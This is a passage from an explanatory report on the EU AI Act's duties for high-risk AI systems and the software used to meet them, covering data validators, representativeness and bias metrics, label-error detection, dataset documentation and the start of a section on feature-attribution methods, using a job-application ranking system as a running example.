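# Software for Human Oversight, Explainability and Record Keeping in High-Risk AI: What Exists and How It Is Evaluated

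## What the EU AI Act requires and where software is used to meet it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts AI by the risk its use poses. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places few duties on most systems. Of the systems it permits, those classed as high-risk face the strictest requirements, which cover the data behind a system, its automatic logs, the information its users receive and its oversight by people. Vendors and open-source projects offer software for each of these areas, including programs that check data sets, explain a model's outputs, hold cases for human review, record what a system did, or track outstanding legal duties.

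The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. Older summaries are therefore unreliable on dates and some details. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows additions in green and deletions in red.

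The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to AI that is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product. AI in some medical devices is an example. The second depends on what the system is used for, and Annex III lists high-risk purposes in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use.

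Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, as software that scores job applicants does.

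### Providers, deployers and a running example

Suppose a software company sells a system that ranks job applications, and an employer uses it on 10,000 applications a month. The system scores each application from 0 to 100 and sorts the list by score. Recruiters work down from the top to decide whom to interview. The numbers are illustrative.

The software company is the provider, the organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. An employer that built the system in-house would be both provider and deployer.

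An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If its recruiters use a general chatbot, which the vendor never offered for hiring, to rank applicants, the employer has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and Article 25 treats the employer as the provider. Under the amended article, the original vendor must cooperate by handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors may add such a clause to their terms.

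### What the articles require, and of whom

Article 10 requires the provider to train, validate and test its model on data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must know where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them, and must state what it assumes the data measure. It must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. The article contains no thresholds. A program can count the past applications that lack a date of birth or a job history, but the provider has to judge whether the data are sufficiently representative and defend that judgement.

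Detecting bias against an ethnic group usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. An amendment moved the exception for this purpose from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A provider may process such sensitive data where bias detection strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must control and document access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The amendment also extended the exception to deployers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that Article 4a took effect with the amendment, and that extending the exception to other parties does not oblige them to look for bias.

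Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum content of a log. It has no such list for other high-risk systems, so the provider of the ranking system must decide which events to record, at least until a European standard on logging is ready. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. If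 the ranking system logs every score, six months of logs will cover about 60,000 applications (an illustrative figure).

Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that a well-documented score needs no feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. The article does not make clear whether a recruiter can interpret a bare score of 71 without such an explanation.

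Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let the person overseeing the system understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. It must also let that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the provider does not have to show that overseers resist it. The safeguards should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer to put in place.

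Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if a risk appears and report serious incidents. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The 2026 amendment relaxed the Article 4 duty to foster AI literacy among staff, which no longer requires an organisation to guarantee that any individual has a particular level of knowledge, but it left the requirement for competent overseers unchanged.

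Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from a deployer that makes a decision about them based on output from an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it. Data protection law contains a similar right, on which the EU's Court of Justice has ruled. In the example, a rejected applicant would write to the employer, who did not build the model and may know little about how it arrives at a score. The quality of the employer's answer is therefore limited by the material that the provider supplied under Article 13.

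### No tool carries the Act's approval

All of these duties apply to AI systems and the organisations behind them. The Act does not name products, prescribe explanation methods or fairness metrics, or provide for a register of approved compliance software. Article 14 refers to "human-machine interface tools" and to interpretation tools, but does not specify any. If a vendor advertises a logging package as "AI Act compliant", the phrase has no legal standing. The package might help a particular system meet Article 12, or it might record the wrong events.

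The Act provides for a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it is marketed. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this assessment alone, by internal control. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which outside assessment bodies have a role. Reports from a data checker or an explanation library therefore go into a file that the provider itself evaluates, and an authority may first open that file after something has gone wrong.

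Article 25(4) requires third parties that supply tools, services or components used or integrated in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Third parties that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tools are general-purpose AI models. A provider that uses a free and open-source library to explain its rankings therefore cannot use this article to obtain information or technical access from the library's developers, and must find out for itself how well the method works on its model.

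The EU will supply some paperwork aids of its own, which do not test AI systems. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must develop a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool", for deployers that have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The Commission must also draw up a simplified form for technical documentation, which small and medium-sized companies may use and outside assessors must accept.

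### When the duties apply

The amendment moved the Act's starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and warned that costs would otherwise rise disproportionately.

Sources differ on when the amendment was adopted. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed text, dates the European Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date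 of adoption, which conflicts with the official record.

The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies from the general date, 2 August 2026. A rejected applicant probably cannot use it yet, because the right depends on a class of systems whose defining article does not apply until December 2027, and Article 111(2) exempts operators of systems that reached the market before then.

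A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, this exemption applies to the type and model, so one lawful sale before the date is enough to exempt units sold years later. If the company in the example sold its first ranking system in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to new employers without meeting Articles 10 to 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recitals do not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change of design, which will matter a great deal to a company that retrains its model every few months.

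What the Act requires for products under Annex I may still change. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit how particular requirements apply, including those on data, logs and oversight.

### Harmonised standards and guidelines

The articles are short and general. The EU usually turns such provisions into engineering requirements through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written at the European Commission's request. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's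 FAQ describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system must then disprove conformity. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act. Providers can also show compliance by other means, but without the presumption.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight and quality management. The list has no separate item for the deployer's duties under Article 26 or for explanations under Article 86, so even a complete set of standards may give the employer in the example little guidance.

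The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. The drafters missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The only standard finished so far, EN 18286, specifies a quality management system, the set of policies and procedures by which a provider organises its design, testing, data handling and record keeping under Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The October publication date given in some accounts is the date of its citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database that tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal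 published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. EN 18286 therefore carries the presumption of conformity within its scope. A provider that follows it can presume that its procedures meet Article 17, but not that its logs satisfy Article 12 or that its recruiters can oversee the ranking.

The standards on those questions are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets, prEN 18283 on managing bias, and the three parts of prEN 18229 on logging, transparency and human oversight, as of July ("pr" marks a draft). In October, the Parliament's timeline still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development. Some international standards are further along. ISO/IEC TS 6254, on approaches to explainability, came out in 2025, but the EU has not cited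 it and it gives no presumption of conformity. Providers cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, either, because the European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the quality management that the Act requires.

Official guidance is no further advanced. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They only help a provider decide whether its system is high-risk. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding, that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that separate guidelines will cover the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of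 the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on both subjects among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. As of early December, the Commission appears to have published neither of these, nor the final classification guidelines. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale, a main use of logs, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply.

### Five kinds of software

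Volume is one reason organisations use software to meet these duties. If a recruiter spent two minutes checking each of the 10,000 monthly applications in the example, the work would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the time of two full-time staff, and would undo most of the saving that the employer bought the system for. Other duties cannot be done by hand, such as logging each score as it is produced or working out from a large model's parameters why one applicant scored higher than another.

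The software falls into five kinds, though many commercial products combine several. They also use one another's output. For example, a review screen may display feature attributions, a log may record that the overseer saw them and overrode the score, and a compliance platform may collect both as evidence. Compliance management includes compliance checkers, which take an AI system's description or documents and report which legal duties apply or are unmet.

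| Kind of software | Articles | Input | Output | Main users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 10, 4a | Training, validation and test sets, such as past applications and hiring decisions | Reports on errors, gaps, the make-up of the data and differences between groups | The provider's data scientists |
| Explanation | 13, 14, 86 | The model and one or more of its inputs, such as a single application | Feature attributions or other accounts of why an output came out as it did | The provider's developers; the deployer's overseers and the staff who answer applicants |
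| Oversight | 14, 26 | The system's outputs, often with a measure of confidence | Cases for human review, decisions to accept or override, a command to stop | The deployer's overseers |
| Logging | 12, 19, 26 | Events in and around the running system | Time-stamped records that people can search and keep for the required period | Engineers at the provider and the deployer; investigators and authorities |
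| Compliance management | 11 (technical documentation), 17, and the other articles as a checklist | Descriptions of the system, answers to questionnaires, reports from other tools | Lists of duties and gaps, draft documentation, collected evidence | Compliance staff and lawyers, mostly at the provider |

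## Tools that check training and test data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* also requires the data to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system will assess. A provider may combine several data sets to meet these criteria, so one set can fill a gap in another. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. For example, five years of job applications to Dutch logistics firms may be unsuitable for a system that ranks nurses for an Austrian hospital, even if the records are free of errors.

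Software can compute something for each of these properties, but every computation depends on a choice that the article leaves to the provider.

| Property | What software can compute | What people have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | Share of records from the right country, occupation and period; how strongly each field predicts the outcome | Whether past hiring decisions are a sensible thing to predict |
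| Sufficiently representative | Each group's share, and its distance from a reference population | Which population is the reference, which groups matter, how close is close enough |
| Free of errors | Broken rules, duplicates, labels that a model finds improbable | Whether a flagged value is really wrong, and how many errors are tolerable |
| Complete | Empty fields and missing categories | Which fields, people and situations the purpose calls for |
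| Appropriate statistical properties | Averages, spreads and error rates for each group, with their uncertainty | Which of these properties are appropriate |

Data engineers usually check completeness by looking for empty fields in each record, but *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) points out that the Act's notion of completeness also includes coverage of the population. A file with no empty fields can still be incomplete if it contains almost no applicants with a career break.

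Some providers cannot inspect most of the data behind their system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist, developed with a bank, for a recruitment system that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. The system uses another company's language model without further training. The provider of such a system remains responsible for compliance but depends on the model's developer for information. Under Article 10(6), if development does not involve training a model, only the test data have to meet the criteria. It is unclear whether this covers a provider that does no training itself but builds on a model someone else trained. In either case, the provider can fully check only its own test set.

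### Rule-based validators

A rule-based validator checks a data set against conditions someone has written and reports where the data break them. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes this as the common architecture of the main open-source tools, including Great Expectations and Amazon's Deequ. For example, a data scientist working on the ranking system might require that at least 98% of applications contain a job history, that years of experience lie between 0 and 60, and that no application number appears twice. The tool applies the rules each time new data arrive and lists the failures. A team can also set it to stop training when a rule fails.

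*Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes how Google's TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) generates a schema from earlier data sets. Once a user approves the schema, TFDV compares the statistics of later data with it and warns of anomalies. This saves work, but any faults in the earlier data carry over into the schema. If the first batch contained hardly any applicants over 55, the tool will not warn when later data lacks them too.

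A rule can also be wrong. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* gives the example of a rule that expects every street name to be "Unknown", which flags valid addresses and accepts the errors. A report with no failures shows only that the data satisfy the rules, so somebody also has to review the rules.

*Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared Great Expectations, Deequ and a third open-source tool, Evidently, with three commercial products. The open-source tools found only exact duplicates, while the commercial ones could also match records that differ by a spelling mistake. This matters for test data because, if the same person applied twice under slightly different names, one record may end up in the training set and the other in the test set, making the system's measured accuracy too high. None of the open-source tools indicated how certain a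 rule's result was, and none of the six products used a language model to check the data directly. The comparison relied on vendors' websites, documentation and code repositories, so it covers which features the products offer, not how well they work.

Dong, Palpanas and Sahri (2025), in *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework*, measured error detection by planting errors in a data set of hotel bookings and one of credit card applications. They damaged 20% of the values in three columns with gaps, typing errors or impossible numbers, then drew 50 clean and 50 damaged batches from each data set.

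Deequ's automatically generated rules caught every damaged batch of hotel data, but their average accuracy was only 0.53, so they must also have rejected about 47 of the 50 clean batches. Manual tuning raised Deequ's accuracy to 1.0 on the hotel data and 0.97 on the credit data. TFDV's automatic rules found everything except the impossible numbers in the credit data, all of which they missed until the researchers tuned the rules.

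Even after tuning, neither tool caught any batch in which the planted errors were conflicts between fields, such as people employed for longer than they had been alive. This result needs some caution because Dong and colleagues were promoting their own rival tool, which scored 1.0 on all these tests, and they tuned its competitors themselves. A rule that compares employment with age is also easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Dong and colleagues graded the tools on whole batches with heavy damage, so the results don't show how many individual errors a validator would find in a mostly clean file. They concede that their own tool may miss a single bad record among a few thousand.

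For Article 10, these results support using validators to catch routine faults if someone who knows the data adjusts the rules, but not relying on a tool's proposed rules alone.

### Measuring representativeness

To check representativeness, software compares the make-up of the data with that of a reference population. One common measure is the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring. For each group, take its share of the data, *a*, and its share of the reference population, *e*, and add up the results:

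PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

The index is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. Suppose applicants over 55 make up 3% of the training data and 12% of the system's intended population. The older group contributes (0.03 − 0.12) × ln(0.03 / 0.12), or about 0.125. Everyone else contributes (0.97 − 0.88) × ln(0.97 / 0.88), or about 0.009. The total is about 0.13.

Analysts conventionally treat values below 0.1 as a small shift, values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. Neither the index nor these cut-offs appears in the Act. "Moderate" is an odd description of data in which a group appears at a quarter of its proper share. The value is this low because the sum covers only two groups, and the large one hardly changes.

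The choice of reference population affects the result even more. The 12% might describe the working-age population, while people over 55 might make up only 6% of those who apply for the jobs. The index falls to about 0.02 against that benchmark, and the same data pass easily. But the low share of applicants might result from job advertisements that discourage older people. The index cannot show which benchmark is right, so a provider that reports 0.02 should explain why it chose applicants over the wider population.

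The result also depends on how the analyst groups people. If the over-55s are placed in a single over-40 group, the gap may disappear. If a group is missing from the data, the formula has no finite value, and software usually substitutes a small constant, which then determines the result. Companies also run the index on live data to detect drift, a change in the cases a system receives after release.

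### Finding wrong labels

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether recruiters invited a past applicant to interview. Recital 67 of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 67*, applies the quality criteria to labels as well as to the rest of the data. A validator can check that each label is either "invited" or "rejected", but not whether it is correct.

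Cleanlab, an open-source library that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for wrong labels with a method called confident learning:

1. It splits the data into parts and trains a model several times, each time leaving one part out. Every application thus gets a predicted probability from a model that has not seen it.
2. It sets a threshold for each label: the average probability that the models gave to that label among the records that carry it. If the invited applicants received an average probability of 0.70 for "invited", the threshold is 0.70 (an illustrative figure).
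3. It looks for records that exceed the threshold of a label they do not have. A rejected applicant with a predicted 0.85 for "invited" becomes a suspect.
4. It ranks the suspects so that people can review the most doubtful ones first.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Human reviewers confirmed that about 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, and the researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets. With about half of its flags false, the method is acceptable for selecting labels for human review but not for deleting them automatically. The confirmation rate does not measure how many wrong labels the method missed.

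People could mostly agree on the labels in those test sets, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Hiring data lack such labels, because a recruiter's decision to reject someone does not establish that the person was unsuitable. The method also assumes that errors depend on the label, not on the individual record. If past recruiters consistently turned down good applicants over 55, the model will learn to predict those rejections, so the tool will not flag them. It may even flag the few older applicants who did get an interview. Cleanlab can find data entry mistakes, but finding systematic unfairness requires comparing groups.

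### Comparing groups with bias toolkits

The provider must search for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when its rankings shape the next round of hiring data. Fairlearn, originally from Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are the best-known open-source toolkits for finding biases. Fairlearn users supply the recorded outcomes, the model's predictions and a column that assigns each person to a group. *Fairlearn* (2023) describes how the library computes a chosen metric for each group and then the differences or ratios between them. AI Fairness 360 can also examine a data set before any model exists. According to *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the toolkit reports the difference and the ratio between the groups' base rates, which are the shares of each group with a favourable outcome.

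Suppose the training data cover 10,000 past applications, and recruiters invited 36 of 300 applicants over 55 and 1,940 of the other 9,700. The invitation rates would then be 12% and 20%, a ratio of 0.60. Many analysts would compare this ratio with 0.80, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, which US federal agencies issued in guidelines in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule has no standing as a test in EU law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that it also fails to capture disparate impact, the US legal doctrine for which toolkits often use it as shorthand.

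Only 36 older applicants were invited, so the ratio's 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.44 to 0.82, and just includes the threshold. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst compares invitations or rejections. Recruiters rejected 88% of the older applicants and 80% of the others, which gives a ratio of 0.91 (80 divided by 88), above the threshold.

EU law has no comparable number. Directive 2000/78/EC, which covers age discrimination at work, requires an employer to justify any apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A ratio of 0.60 might therefore be lawful and one of 0.85 unlawful, depending on the justification. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and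 found no consistent threshold for an unlawful disparity and no fixed way to choose the comparison group. It proposed that developers report a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for courts to interpret. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, separately among people who are alike on a legitimate criterion such as occupation.

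#### Small groups

The toolkits can also compare a model's errors on test data. One common metric is the true-positive rate, which in hiring is the share of suitable applicants whom the system ranks high enough for an interview. If a test set contains 60 suitable applicants over age 55 and the system ranks 48 of them high enough, the rate is 0.80. The standard error is the square root of 0.80 × 0.20 / 60, or about 0.052, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.90.

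If the rate for everyone else is 0.88, measured on several thousand people, the gap of 0.08 has an interval of about −0.02 to 0.18. The data are compatible with no gap and with one that would deny an interview to nearly a fifth of suitable older applicants. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many suitable older applicants. If older people make up 3% of applicants and 12% of them are suitable, even the original 60 require about 16,700 test applications, well over a month of the employer's volume.

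It may be most useful to read "sufficiently representative" for a test set as having enough data on each group to measure how the system treats that group. A group can have its proper share of the data and still be too small for this. A provider hides this problem if it reports a single rate for each group without an uncertainty interval.

#### Whether the toolkits agree

The toolkits agree on simple quantities such as selection rates, but combine and evaluate them differently. Suppose a model's true-positive rate is 0.10 lower for older applicants and its false-positive rate is 0.10 higher. Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" takes the larger of the two gaps, ignoring their signs, and returns 0.10. The "average odds difference" in AI Fairness 360 averages the signed gaps and returns zero. Both results are correct under their own definitions, so a compliance file has to state the metric's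 formula as well as its name.

The toolkits also differ in the thresholds they suggest. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* found that Aequitas, a toolkit from the University of Chicago, relied heavily on a range of 0.8 to 1.25 and applied it even to metrics the rule was never meant for. AI Fairness 360 showed the four-fifths threshold in a tutorial, and Fairlearn suggested no threshold. The paper mentions a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% they found in AI Fairness 360. The makers of the toolkits did not intend to supply a verdict on fairness. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) noted in *Aequitas* that there was no consensus on which metric to use, and *AI Fairness 360* states that no single metric is best in all contexts.

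Most published comparisons of the toolkits cover features and ease of use. *OxonFair* (2024), which introduces a competing toolkit, cites a study that rated Fairlearn among the most user-friendly and AI Fairness 360 as the least. Usability affects whether engineers run the checks, but not whether a metric fits the legal question.

#### Correcting the data

The toolkits also offer ways to reduce a bias a provider has found. One method in AI Fairness 360, reweighing, leaves the records unchanged but makes some count for more in training. Each record's weight is the share of the data its combination of group and outcome would have if group and outcome were independent, divided by that combination's actual share. In the example, older applicants are 3% of the data and invited applicants 19.76%, so independence would make invited older applicants 0.593% of the data. Their actual share is 0.36%,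 so each of them gets a weight of about 1.65.

Reweighing gives both groups the same weighted invitation rate, but it does not establish that the original decisions were unfair or that the new balance is right. It also does not correct for older people who never applied, and the model still has only 36 invited older applicants to learn from.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

All these comparisons require the provider to know which group each person belongs to. For age and sex, an ordinary legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is enough. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories of data, for which the provider can rely on the exception in Article 4a of the AI Act. Recital 70 links the original version of that exception to the GDPR's "substantial public interest" ground.

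According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, the widened exception also covers providers and deployers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk, on the same conditions. Everyone who uses the exception must follow the limits on access, sharing and retention, apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, and record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not be sufficient.

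One remaining difficulty for the ranking system is the ban on sharing the data. The employer can ask applicants about their ethnicity, but the software company has the model and the expertise. Read literally, the ban prevents the employer from giving the software company the data it has collected, and it may also prevent either company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The workable arrangement is probably for the employer to run the software company's test software on its own premises and return only group totals.

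The other difficulty is that measuring a small ethnic group's true-positive rate with any precision takes hundreds of suitable applicants from that group, and the provider has to collect sensitive data from many more people to find them. The text does not specify the level of precision beyond which more data are no longer strictly necessary. Applicants may also decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who answer.

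*The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an analysis from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, cautions that an organisation may need data on ethnicity to build a non-discriminatory system and still fail to build one even with access to it.

### Recording where data came from

Article 10(2) requires the provider's data management to cover where a data set came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. No program can work out either fact from the records. Applicants, for instance, sent their CVs to get a job, so using them to train a ranking model raises a separate question under data protection law.

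Datasheets are the best-known format for this information. Gebru and colleagues proposed them in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) as a list of questions that a data set's creators answer in prose. The questions cover why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Several closely match the wording of Article 10(2). The quality of the answers depends on the creators' memory and candour.

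Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts such information into a file that software can read. It describes a data set's files, the fields in them and how they fit together, and an extension adds details on collection and labelling. A program can then load the data without special code and check that the description follows the format, but it cannot check whether the description is true. For example, a Croissant file that gives the collection period as 2019 to 2024 is still valid if the applications date from 2012.

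People often leave the forms incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a large public repository of models and data. Every recommended section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded data sets, but for 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A filled section may still be uninformative, so these percentages are an upper limit on the share of data sets that are well documented.

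Documentation also has to be updated when the data change. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates the Act's duties into verification steps, includes a check on data set versions and schema changes. Without a record of these, a provider cannot tell which version of the data a model was trained on, and a validation report that found no problems may refer to data the team has since replaced. Reconstructing this history later takes a lot of work. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) examines the difficulties practitioners face when asked to show that training data meet quality and compliance requirements.

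### Draft standards on data sets and bias

Two draft European standards may eventually turn some of these judgements into defined procedures. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes prEN 18284 as defining metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct data sets are. The other, prEN 18283, covers how to assess and treat unintended bias in data and in the design of algorithms.

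*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), an outline by the convenor of the responsible working group, lists the chapters in the dataset draft of June 2025 as governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use, including the independence of test data. The bias draft had a section on measures of bias, which Davenport marked "help welcomed". The group was not standardising the rule on sensitive data because, according to Davenport, the rule is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, there was little earlier work to draw on, and nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

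The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are unlikely to set fixed thresholds for data quality. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for criteria by which providers select their data quality metrics and for the evidence they need to justify the selection. According to the brief, existing international standards are not enough because they tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people the system affects. Until the harmonised standards are available, providers can use the data quality measures in one of these international standards, ISO/IEC 5259-2, but this gives them no presumption of conformity.

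The drafters planned to submit both texts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, but the bias standard, prEN 18283, is further along than the dataset standard. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026. This suggests that the public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, has begun or is about to. DIN's page for the dataset standard listed no public draft in August.

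CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, with comments held over for the next version. ETUC reports that the quality management standard drew 1,288 comments at enquiry and fell short of the required approval, so it had to go to a final vote. It reached the Official Journal about eleven months after its enquiry began in late 2025. At that pace, the bias standard would get there in about October 2027, two months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, and the dataset standard later still. The company in the example will therefore probably have to choose its reference population, metrics and tolerances before either standard is available.

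## Tools that explain a system's outputs

The provider's developers, the deployer's overseers and, under Article 86, some of the people affected may need to know why a model gave a particular output. Explanation software takes in the model and one of its inputs, such as a single job application. Many methods also need a background dataset, which is a sample of other applications used for comparison. The software usually produces a feature attribution, with one number for each input field. Suppose the ranking system gives an applicant 71 and its average score is 52. The attribution might be +14 for experience, +8 for a forklift licence and −3 for a gap in employment, which add up to the difference of 19.

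This explanation is local, because it concerns one output. Global explanations describe a model's general behaviour. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how the average score changes with the value of one field. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) found more than 100 explanation methods in 30 surveys, but about 82% of the methods appeared in fewer than five surveys. Local feature attribution is "one extremely popular approach", according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), and its best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

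### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute to it in different combinations. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

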